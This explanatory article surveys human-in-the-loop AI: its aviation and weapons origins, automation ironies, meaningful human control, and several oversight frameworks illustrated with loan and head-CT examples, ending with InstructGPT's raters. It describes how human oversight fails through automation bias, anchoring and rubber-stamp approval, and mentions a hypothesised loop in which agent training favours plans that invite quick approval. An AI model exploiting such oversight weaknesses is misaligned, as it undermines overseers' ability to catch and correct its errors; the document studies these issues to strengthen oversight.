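# Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems: How People Are Placed in AI Decisions and What Makes Their Part Meaningful

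## What "human in the loop" means and where the phrase comes from

A human-in-the-loop system is a computer system that needs something from a person, such as a judgement or an approval, before it can produce a decision. If the system runs without waiting for the person, but the person watches it and can stop or change what it does, the usual term is human on the loop. If nobody can step in, the human is out of the loop. Everyday usage is looser. Machine-learning researchers also use "in the loop" for people who label data months before the system decides anything. Companies and regulators use the phrase for almost any arrangement that involves a person. They use it often because human oversight is one of the most popular answers to worries about AI, as Wilson, Swana and colleagues note in *Humanwashing* (2026).

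### A loan application from start to finish

Suppose a bank uses AI to help decide on loans. The AI is built around a model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The table follows one application, though the model's part in it begins long before the applicant applies.

| Stage | What happens | Where a person can enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
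| Data collection | The bank assembles records of past borrowers | Staff choose the records and label who defaulted |
| Training | Software fits the model to those records | Engineers correct the model on hard cases and judge when it is good enough |
| Model output | The model returns, say, a 12% chance of default for this applicant | A loan officer reads the figure and looks into the file behind it |
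| Decision | The figure becomes a yes or a no | An officer decides, or a supervisor watches automatic decisions and halts some |
| Effect | The money or a refusal letter goes out | Someone stops the payment or recalls the letter |
| Later review | Complaints and defaults come in | A reviewer reverses the decision, or an auditor checks many at once |

At the decision stage, the bank can install an approval gate, where the application waits until an officer says yes or no. Or it can let the model settle the clear cases and pass on those where an officer is likely to do better, which researchers call deferral. When an officer replaces the model's answer, this is called an override. Formal frameworks divide these arrangements into finer categories, but the table already shows that a person's place in the process limits whom they can help. The loan officer can help a particular applicant without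 changing the model, while someone who labels old loans slightly affects every later applicant but can't step in for any one of them.

*Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) similarly distinguishes a human who guides the model from a human who interprets its result. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to the whole life of a system, from the first requirements to operations and governance. This is a sensible checklist for designers, but it also means that practically every bank has a human in the loop somewhere, so the applicant learns nothing from the phrase alone.

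The model in the table returns one number. Developers train a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, on very large amounts of text, and it produces text in reply. It could summarise the applicant's bank statements for the officer. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal. It might request a missing payslip, query a credit agency, update the file and send the letter. Each step is another point at which a person could take part. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents generate these steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that long texts often have no single correct answer to check against.

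Designers commonly put an officer next to a model in the hope of complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. But Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations showed losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones. They also showed losses when the AI outperformed the person and gains when it did not. This is a hard benchmark, since a pair can miss it and still do better than its weaker member. Still, a bank whose model already outperforms its officers cannot assume that adding an officer improves the decisions. It may have other reasons to add one, such as wanting somebody to answer for the outcome.

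### Pilots, weapons operators and labellers

Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. The person in the loop had a different job in each.

In aviation the loop was literal. A sensor measures the state of the aircraft, a controller compares it with the desired state, an actuator moves a control surface to shrink the difference, and the sensor measures again. McRuer and Krendel (1962), in *The Man-Machine System Concept*, treated the human operator as an active component of such a closed loop, and engineers wrote equations for the human part. Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a report for NASA, represented the pilot by

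- a gain, which sets how strongly the pilot responds to an error
- a reaction delay, normally of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds
- a lag in nerves and muscles
- two terms, a lead and a further lag, that the pilot adjusts without conscious effort to suit the vehicle.

The adjustment can take as long as 15 to 30 seconds, which Smith thought could be catastrophic in an emergency.

Early aircraft were unstable without a pilot in this loop. By the 1960s the autopilot kept the aircraft stable and the pilot had become, in Smith's words, a "systems manager". According to Smith, a pilot in command needs adequate information and adequate means to interrupt the automatic controls, and can take over a loop only after actively monitoring it. Since such a pilot has to follow events as closely as one who is flying, Smith reasoned, designers may as well give the pilot an essential part, even if a machine would do that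 work efficiently. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied remote control, called the more distant arrangement "supervisory control". Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) quotes the definition, in which operators program a computer intermittently and receive information from it continually, while the computer closes the control loop itself.

In weapons, the person's job is to authorise force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts weapons into three groups: human-in-the-loop weapons fire only on a human command, human-on-the-loop weapons choose targets and fire under an operator who can override them, and human-out-of-the-loop weapons need no human input. Override here mostly means calling off a shot, whereas the loan officer's override substitutes another decision. The US Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* (2009) predicted that people would move increasingly from "in"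 to "on" the loop. It also predicted that by 2047 machines would run the whole cycle from observing to acting in microseconds or less, while humans kept the ability to override them instantaneously. By Smith's figure, a pilot's reaction delay is at least 100,000 microseconds.

This problem arose much earlier in missile defence. The American C-RAM system shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The military analyst Peter Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, says that its operator has about half a second to override it and that few operators are willing to challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgement. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, even when it is wrong. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervision is too limited to matter, whatever its label.

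*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends a human in the loop for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and a human on the loop, who supervises the system, where people may not decide fast enough. This is reasonable engineering advice, but someone too slow to make a decision may well be too slow to veto one.

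The phrase has a more modest meaning in machine learning. In its simplest form, according to *Society-in-the-Loop*, workers label the data from which a model learns. Anyone who marks an email as spam is one of many humans in the spam filter's loop, but nobody expects that person to be vigilant or holds them responsible for what the filter does next. *Society-in-the-Loop* also counts as human-in-the-loop a crisis-counselling system in which a model classifies callers' messages and shows the results to a counsellor in real time, so even within machine learning the phrase covers both brief labelling and sustained work with a model.

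These senses now overlap, partly because one person using an AI agent may do all the jobs. As Mitchell and colleagues describe the role, this user must prevent unintended harm, as a pilot does, and authorise consequential actions, as a weapons operator does, while the same clicks may serve as training data. Combining the roles could cause a problem that none of the older roles would cause alone. A tired user approves quickly, the developer treats the approval as a sign of success, and training then favours confident, easily skimmed plans that invite more quick approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a possible feedback loop and have not measured it.

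The everyday meaning of "in the loop" adds to the confusion. Keeping a friend in the loop means keeping them informed, usually without needing them to act, whereas a control loop exists to carry instructions back to the machine. Wilson and colleagues accept that training with human feedback is a real loop, but stress that nobody designed it to provide oversight. They argue that deployed decision systems contain no real loop, because the outcome does not routinely flow back to where the information came from. This is at least partly true of the loan example, where the bank learns about defaults but an applicant it refused never gets to show that they would have repaid. They call it "humanwashing" when the phrase is used to make a system look safe without disclosing its possible downsides.

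### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that watching a machine is often harder than doing its work, using examples from industrial process plants and flight decks. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

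Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sets the process swinging around the target. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Operators are also usually asked to take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual.

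The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must act on an alarm immediately has no time to do this, and so lacks what later researchers call situation awareness, the perception and comprehension of the relevant state of things.

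Monitoring is also difficult. According to the vigilance studies Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The deepest difficulty is checking the computer's decisions, a task Bainbridge called impossible. If the plant uses a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, no person can verify its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and may rely on the same intuition the computer was meant to replace.

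The most reliable automation may require the greatest investment in training, because operators seldom need to step in. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or at least practise on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. Automatic systems should also make their failures obvious. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient.

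Bainbridge built this argument from earlier studies of operators and ran no experiment to test it as a whole. It applies to some AI systems better than others. A loan officer has no plant to stabilise and can often take an hour over a file, so sudden take-overs are hardly a problem, but the officer still has to check a system that supposedly has better judgement. Mitchell and colleagues think the ironies apply especially to agents, because extended use of AI can erode the abilities needed to oversee it. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise while a long plan is already running. That difference seems real, though the evidence that users of agents lose skills is still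 early and partly self-reported.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners in the weapons debate coined the term "meaningful human control" for what a human who is merely present lacks. In November 2013, Article 36, a British non-profit that works to prevent harm from weapons, asked diplomats in Geneva what constitutes "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits Article 36 with the term and records that civil society and some states took it up.

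*Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), Article 36's memorandum for the diplomats, describes an existing type of weapon. A commander launches a sensor-fused weapon over a chosen area, and it strikes the first object there that matches a programmed profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The commander doesn't choose the object, and a tractor or a school bus could also match. Any control the commander has comes from limits set before launch, which are the profile, the size of the area and how long the weapon searches. If the area is small and the time short, the commander can know what else is there and call off the attack if necessary. Human control can therefore lie in limits that people set beforehand, if those limits are tight enough for someone to foresee the result.

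Article 36 (2016) later listed timely human judgement, the potential for timely intervention and accountability among the key elements of such control, but conceded that the list does not settle how much is enough. The US Department of Defense instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Saxton's *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* (2026) explains that this wording makes the standard depend on context. In November 2026, countries at the UN talks in Geneva gave themselves two years to suggest rules on autonomous weapons. They left open whether the rules would be binding, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Outside war, the law on automated decisions now includes a related standard of meaningful human involvement.

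Article 36 also gave diplomats a simpler example. A person sits at a weapon and presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else about the target. The weapon can't fire without that person, who is therefore in the loop by the strictest definition, but a wire from the light to the button would do the same job. A loan officer who approves whatever the model recommends is in no better position. Both would need something more than a place in the loop for their presence to make a difference.

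## Frameworks for deciding where a person stands in an AI system

Researchers have proposed several frameworks for describing a person's place in an AI system and judging whether that place lets the person affect the outcome. The same arrangement can have opposite names in different frameworks, so they are easiest to compare on a single example.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a patient who has a head CT scan, a set of X-ray images taken in slices, after a fall. Bleeding inside the skull can kill quickly, so the hospital uses an AI tool to analyse each scan as it comes in. The tool marks suspect regions, gives a probability of bleeding and moves suspicious scans to the top of the reading list. A radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, then reads the scan and signs a report. The tool may do badly if the patient moved during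 the scan, has had brain surgery or has calcium deposits. Frequent false alarms make radiologists pay less attention to alerts, while a scan that the tool fails to flag may look safer than it is.

### From suggestions to automatic action

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of an automated system into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. In the hospital, the scanner and the tool acquire and analyse the images with little help, while the radiologist still chooses the diagnosis. The paper describes how far a machine has taken over a decision using a version of a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank developed in the 1970s.

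| Level | What the computer does | What this could mean for a head CT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | The radiologist reads the scan alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The tool lists every diagnosis to consider |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The tool lists the likeliest diagnoses |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The tool suggests "bleeding" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The tool sends its report once the radiologist approves |
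| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The tool sends its report after ten minutes unless the radiologist stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The tool sends its report and notifies the radiologist |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The radiologist has to look up what the tool sent |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The tool notifies the radiologist about some reports |
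| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The tool reports on its own |

The hospital's tool works at about level 4 when it suggests a diagnosis and at about level 7 when it reorders the reading list, because the radiologist sees the new order only after the tool has changed it.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the radiologist does nothing. Suppose the tool drafts a report of "no bleeding" and the radiologist has to leave for an emergency. At level 5 the report and the patient wait for the radiologist to return. At level 6 the report goes out unread when the ten minutes are up. Which level is safer depends on the finding. If the report would send the patient home, waiting is probably better. If the tool has found a bleed and would alert a neurosurgeon, it may be better for the alert to go out unless somebody stops it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive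 vs. Corrective*, call the approval a gate and the veto a switch. They object that a scale of increasing machine authority treats this change in kind as just another step.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose levels mainly by their effects on human performance, such as workload, awareness of the situation and loss of skill, and secondarily by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. Bainbridge similarly argued that automation changes the operator's work as well as replacing some of it. But people often use the ten levels without the rest of the model, as a single scale on which more automation always means less human control. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. The levels also don't describe how carefully the person works. A radiologist is at level 5 whether they study every image before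 approving or approve without opening the scan.

### Who is in control

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, sort systems by who is in charge. They argue that many systems researchers call human-in-the-loop are really AI-in-the-loop, where a person runs the process and makes the decisions with help from the AI.

They compare two examples. In the first, an AI recommends videos and a person corrects inappropriate recommendations. The AI takes the correction into account, but it still decides what to show. In the second, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's painful knee, and an AI suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician can explain that relieving acute pain matters more, or can change the prescription. Both systems exchange information with a person, but the physician's practice would exist without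 the AI. By this reasoning, the bleeding detector is an AI in the loop because radiologists would go on reading scans if the hospital switched it off.

The second of the three differences, after control, is the source of bias. In one passage, Natarajan and colleagues trace bias in human-in-the-loop systems to the data and to the experts who advise the machine, and bias in AI-in-the-loop systems mainly to the model. In their closing discussion, they add that AI-in-the-loop systems are also vulnerable to the way people interpret the output. This later account fits the hospital example better, because the tool might miss more bleeds in patients unlike those it learned from, and a tired radiologist might also take a low score as an all-clear.

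The third difference is evaluation. Developers usually judge a human-in-the-loop system by the machine's own results, such as the share of bleeds it finds and the share of its alarms that are correct. For an AI in the loop, Natarajan and colleagues put more weight on how well the system helps the person and serves the purpose of the work. A hospital would compare patients' health with and without the tool. It could also run an ablation study, which removes one component, such as the marks on the images, to see what changes. A very accurate detector could do poorly in this kind of evaluation if radiologists were already finding the same bleeds just as fast.

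I think this difference in evaluation is the most useful part of the framework, because the test of control gives less definite answers than it seems to.

 

Natarajan and colleagues would automate tasks such as detecting anomalies in MRI scans for early signs of Alzheimer's disease and flagging suspicious payments for a person to confirm, with a human in the loop. They treat choosing a treatment plan from an AI's candidates as a task for an AI in the loop. Flagging a bleed resembles the automated tasks, while diagnosing and treating the patient resembles choosing a treatment plan. Natarajan and colleagues accept that the two types of problem are nested, so a well-defined part of medicine can be a human-in-the-loop problem within a broader AI-in-the-loop one. This is reasonable, but the label then depends on how much of the hospital's work one considers. The framework also leaves out people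 who are only formally in control, such as a radiologist with full authority who nearly always follows the tool.

### What happens if the radiologist does nothing

Baum and Laux define a person's position by their causal role instead of their authority, which makes the usual distinction between "in" and "on" the loop more exact. A person is in the loop if and only if the process cannot produce an effective output without them. A person on the loop can change an output that would otherwise take effect, or change the process itself.

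If the hospital requires a radiologist to sign every report, the radiologist is in the loop, even if signing has become routine. If the tool releases reports on apparently clear scans and a radiologist can stop them, the radiologist is on the loop. A radiologist who stops a report and corrects it becomes necessary for that outcome, though the process as a whole still runs without them. A radiologist who watches and lets a report pass makes no causal difference to it. Baum and Laux still count such watching as a large part of effective oversight, because the radiologist would have stopped a faulty report.

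Where a person stands depends on the process being examined. In their example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm every lane change and so is in the loop for lane changes. The car chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Similarly, the hospital's radiologist is in the loop for the report but only on the loop for the reading list, which the tool reorders by itself. If the tool misses a bleed, the scan may stay near the bottom of the list, and requiring a doctor to sign every report does not prevent that delay.

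Baum and Laux also divide correction by its timing:

- Synchronous correction comes before an output takes effect. A radiologist might watch reports during a ten-minute delay. If the hospital holds all reports until an evening review, that is synchronous too, because no report has taken effect yet.
- Asynchronous correction comes afterwards and changes later decisions. A monthly review of missed bleeds might lead the hospital to lower the tool's alarm threshold, which cannot help a patient who has already gone home.
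- Anticipatory correction sets limits in advance. The hospital might allow automatic reports only for adults who have never had brain surgery.

Almost any design choice limits what a system can do later, so anticipatory correction needs a narrower definition. Baum and Laux require that the limits apply to a live system in a particular setting and that people can revise them after seeing how it behaves. The commander Article 36 describes, who controls a weapon by restricting its search area and time, relies on such limits. Calling this person "on the loop" is a stretch, since they may not be watching at all, but anticipatory correction is a useful category where a machine acts too fast for anyone to interrupt it. In the self-driving car, for example, someone can adjust the sensitivity of emergency braking even though nobody can veto it.

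The taxonomy covers only systems in operation, so the people who labelled the tool's training scans have no position in it. It is also designed not to assess whether the person is good at the job.

### Whether the judgement is independent

Two radiologists can sign reports under the same rules but reach their conclusions in different ways. Baum and Laux therefore add a second dimension, which is how the person forms a judgement. They call it complementary intelligence when the person could in principle form the same judgement by independent means, and hybrid intelligence when the judgement could not have the same content without the system, because the person partly thinks through it. "Complementary" here does not imply that the person and system together do better than either alone.

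The table shows the four combinations of the two dimensions. The first example in each cell comes from Baum and Laux, and the second applies the combination to head CTs.

| | Independent judgement | Jointly formed judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop | A judge weighs a reoffending score alongside their own legal reasoning. A radiologist reads the scan and then checks the tool's marks. | A surgeon operates through a display that adds AI-labelled tissue to the view. A radiologist relies on a computed image that shows bleeding invisible in the ordinary slices. |
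| On the loop | An operator watches warehouse robots and steps in on their own assessment. A radiologist checks automatic reports against the original images. | An intensive-care doctor oversees automatic alerts after the system has reshaped their sense of which patients are in danger. A radiologist supervises automatic reports after learning from the tool which scans look dangerous. |

The judge is a doubtful example of independence. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same case to explain anchoring. A judge who has seen a high risk score is more likely to conclude that the defendant is a high risk, because people selectively notice evidence that fits the number. An anchored judge still passes Baum and Laux's test, because the test is about what the judge could have concluded by other means. But a hospital that wants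 a second check needs to know whether the radiologist actually formed an independent opinion.

Sterz and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to show the AI's output only after the person has decided. This is awkward for the bleeding detector, because a scan's place at the top of the reading list already reveals the result. The hospital would have to hide the reason for the order or give up some of the speed it bought the tool for.

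Baum and Laux worry most about jointly formed judgement when the person is on the loop. The intensive-care doctor is supposed to notice patterns that the system misses, but has learned from that same system what a dangerous pattern looks like. Judgement can be jointly formed to varying degrees, and Baum and Laux leave the question of how to measure this to empirical research.

### Overseeing the tool and the people who use it

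Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor an AI system and able to intervene, in order to substantially reduce the risks the system creates. This makes overseeing a job for someone on the loop, a view they also apply to European law. A radiologist who signs reports can also be an overseer, but the two jobs conflict, because the same person has to clear a long reading list and should also slow down to question the tool.

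Gaube and colleagues put the two jobs in separate layers of a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar. The task layer contains the diagnosis of bleeding, the AI tool, the doctors who use it and the hospital's clinical rules. The oversight layer contains the job of reducing risk, any software that helps with it, the people assigned to it, and their time and lines of communication. Because the layers are made up of roles, one radiologist can appear in both. The oversight layer usually needs at least three parts.

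| Type of oversight | Who does it | What they watch | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | The tool's marks and scores for each patient | Override the tool, get a second opinion, alert other doctors |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Alarm rates, clusters of disagreement and incident reports | Retrain the tool, change the rules for its use, suspend it |
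| Compliance | Compliance officers and regulators | Audits, reports of harm and negligence claims | Order retraining, restrict the tool, withdraw its certification |

At each of these levels, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Suppose a radiologist notices that the tool has missed a bleed in a patient who once had brain surgery. The radiologist corrects the report and records the discrepancy. A safety team finds similar records and stops using the tool for such patients, and a compliance officer checks whether it was ever approved for them. Only the radiologist's correction helps that patient, but without the later steps, radiologists would have to keep catching the same error.

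The process can fail at several points. Information about the error may never reach the overseer, or the overseer may overlook or misread it. Even an overseer who understands the problem may lack the authority or skill to act, or may find that stopping the tool at that moment is too disruptive.

Gaube and colleagues describe three aims for oversight, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, for instance when a scan is too blurred for the tool to process. In error detection, the person recognises a wrong output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person corrects wrong outputs and relies on right ones well enough that the two together do better than either alone.

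A made-up example shows how a hospital can achieve error detection without synergy. Suppose that 100 scans show bleeding, of which the tool alone would miss 10 and the radiologist alone would miss 8. Working with the tool, the radiologist finds 6 of the 10 bleeds it missed but wrongly dismisses 5 of its correct alarms. Together they miss 9. The radiologist has caught most of the tool's misses and improved on its result, but would have missed one fewer bleed working alone.

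Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example exposed a risk that responsibility would be unclear between two overseers. This shows that the template can help people find gaps in a plan, but not that oversight planned this way reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues leave open how to test whether oversight works and what to do where it cannot work.

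### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. In their account an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The radiologist must be able to change the report or the treatment that follows. A broken stop button, or an objection that the hospital ignores by default, is only a "pseudo-option".
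- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation. The radiologist has to understand the scan, the tool's weak points, the available interventions and their likely results, though this knowledge need not be perfect.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can undermine this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
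- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. A radiologist who only wants to empty the reading list may have the other three and still be ineffective.

They argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. A hospital that allows its radiologists only a few seconds per scan therefore takes away some of their knowledge, and perhaps some of their power to act, which weakens the grounds for blaming them. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers in such positions can become scapegoats for designers and organisations.

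There is some evidence that people's sense of power is linked to their sense of knowledge. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are perceptions of responsibility, so they do not show how well either group could have prevented harm, but they suggest that an overseer with nothing to decide may feel less involved in the outcome.

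Many practical measures affect several conditions at once. Training that includes deliberate system errors can teach overseers to recognise such errors later. Accountability is harder to get right, because a radiologist who expects to explain a decision may pay closer attention, but may let a doubtful output stand if every override requires a written report. Someone who both uses and oversees a system may have conflicting goals, as when a hiring manager has to correct unfairness and fill the post with the apparently best candidate. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on the study of work to suggest that a satisfying job could make good intentions more likely, though designers may not be able to stop an overseer with bad ones.

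The main weakness of the four conditions is the word "enough". An overseer has enough knowledge if they know enough to achieve their objectives, so a hospital can't work out from the definition alone how much training to provide. Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is intentional, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different kinds of power and knowledge. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given setting requires. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by the reduction in harm, which a hospital could try to measure, but it may discover that an arrangement is bad only after someone has been hurt.

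### Control without anyone watching

The four conditions describe a person assigned to oversee a system. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) call for a broader kind of control, which can exist even if nobody is present when the machine acts. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people have the control that responsibility requires if the mechanism behind an action responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

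Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. The requirement about facts draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. The bleeding detector tracks bleeding if it would flag a bleed in a wide range of circumstances and would not flag the same patient if there were no bleed. No real tool does this every time, so somebody has to decide how reliable it must be.

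A tool can produce correct answers without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, if most of the bleeds in a bleeding detector's training data came from one scanner, the detector might learn to recognise that scanner's images and miss bleeds in images from another.

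Tracking reasons is more demanding. If the hospital decides that missing a bleed is far worse than raising a false alarm, this condition requires the system's behaviour to change accordingly, for example by flagging more doubtful scans. But radiologists may want fewer interruptions while managers want shorter waiting times. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study that applies the framework to computer advice for physicians, points out that someone must establish whose reasons count, and which ones. The framework leaves that choice to moral and political argument. It also allows control to be meaningful when the goal is bad. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and so deserves blame.

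The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Responsibility can go back to an earlier moment, as with a drunk driver who chose to drink knowing they would drive.

One person must meet both parts of the condition, which rules out the common arrangement where some people understand the tool and others are responsible for its use. Suppose the tool's engineers know that it fails on patients who have had brain surgery but assume that radiologists will deal with this. The radiologists accept responsibility for their reports but overestimate the tool because nobody has trained them on its limits. On this account, nobody has meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between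 the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it.

A hospital could close the gap by training radiologists or by simplifying the conditions the tool works in. For self-driving cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes that keep the cars away from cyclists and pedestrians they can't handle. The hospital could likewise keep patients who have had brain surgery out of the tool's queue. Such measures may give better control than a tired person with a veto, but they don't guarantee that anyone will notice tonight's error in time. The framework also offers no measure of how much tracking or tracing is enough. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that the concept has also remained vague and contested in law.

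### One radiologist under several names

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two arrangements. In one, a radiologist reads every scan with the tool's advice and signs the report. In the other, when a scan appears clear, the tool issues the report by itself after a delay, during which a radiologist can stop the report.

| Framework | Radiologist reads and signs | Tool reports, radiologist can stop it |
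| --- | --- | --- |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Level 4 | Level 6 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | AI in the loop | Human in the loop |
| Baum and Laux | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
| Gaube and colleagues | User of the tool, and real-time overseer if assigned that role | Real-time overseer |

A hospital that promises a "human in the loop" could therefore mean that the AI is in charge, which the phrase implies for Natarajan and colleagues, or that the AI can't finish without the radiologist, which it implies for Baum and Laux. Either arrangement could pass or fail the conditions of Sterz and colleagues and the tracking and tracing conditions, which add no further names for arrangements.

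The disagreement is mostly verbal, because the frameworks are about different facts, all of which can be true of one hospital. Whatever the radiologist's role is called, it matters whether a report takes effect when the radiologist does nothing, and whether a correction arrives in time for the current patient or only for later ones. Baum and Laux call these two kinds of correction synchronous and asynchronous, and Gaube and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between real-time and systemic oversight. Natarajan and colleagues' question about who runs the process also matters, since it affects whether the hospital should test the tool alone or the whole practice of reading scans.

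The distinction between holding a position and being able to use it also survives. Sterz et al., Baum and Laux, and Gaube et al. all insist on it, but Kevin Baum is an author of all three papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reached a similar conclusion earlier, starting instead from the philosophy of free will.

The frameworks do much less for the patient, who has the most at stake in the example. None of them gives the patient a way to question the tool's result or ask for another reading. In Gaube and colleagues' account of the hospital, patients can influence oversight mainly through complaints and negligence claims, which may come only after the harm has happened.

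## People who rate a chatbot's answers

Much of a chatbot's manner comes from people who read sample answers and mark the better ones. The developer uses their marks to train or score the model. These raters never see the chatbot answer a real user and have no part in any live decision, so their feedback is evaluation-only. Natarajan and colleagues would still call such a system human-in-the-loop, but Baum and Laux's taxonomy has no position for these raters.

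### The raters behind InstructGPT

In 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more story ideas, while InstructGPT began the story. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that became widely known through ChatGPT.

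OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers did the same flagging and ranking, and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Nineteen contractors later answered a voluntary survey. The most common nationalities among them were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35.

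The contractors first wrote example answers, which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate. Then they compared answers that models had written. The screen showed a request, usually from an OpenAI customer, and one answer to it. The contractor scored the answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or failed to follow the instruction. After scoring each answer, the contractor ranked all four to nine answers to the same request, with ties allowed. A clock showed the time spent. Contractors could skip requests that were too unclear and ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room.

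The contractors could not see where an answer would be used. OpenAI at first asked them whether answers were potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the text would be used. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the contractors lacked epistemic access to the situation they were judging.

OpenAI also decided what "better" meant. It told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness for the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation.

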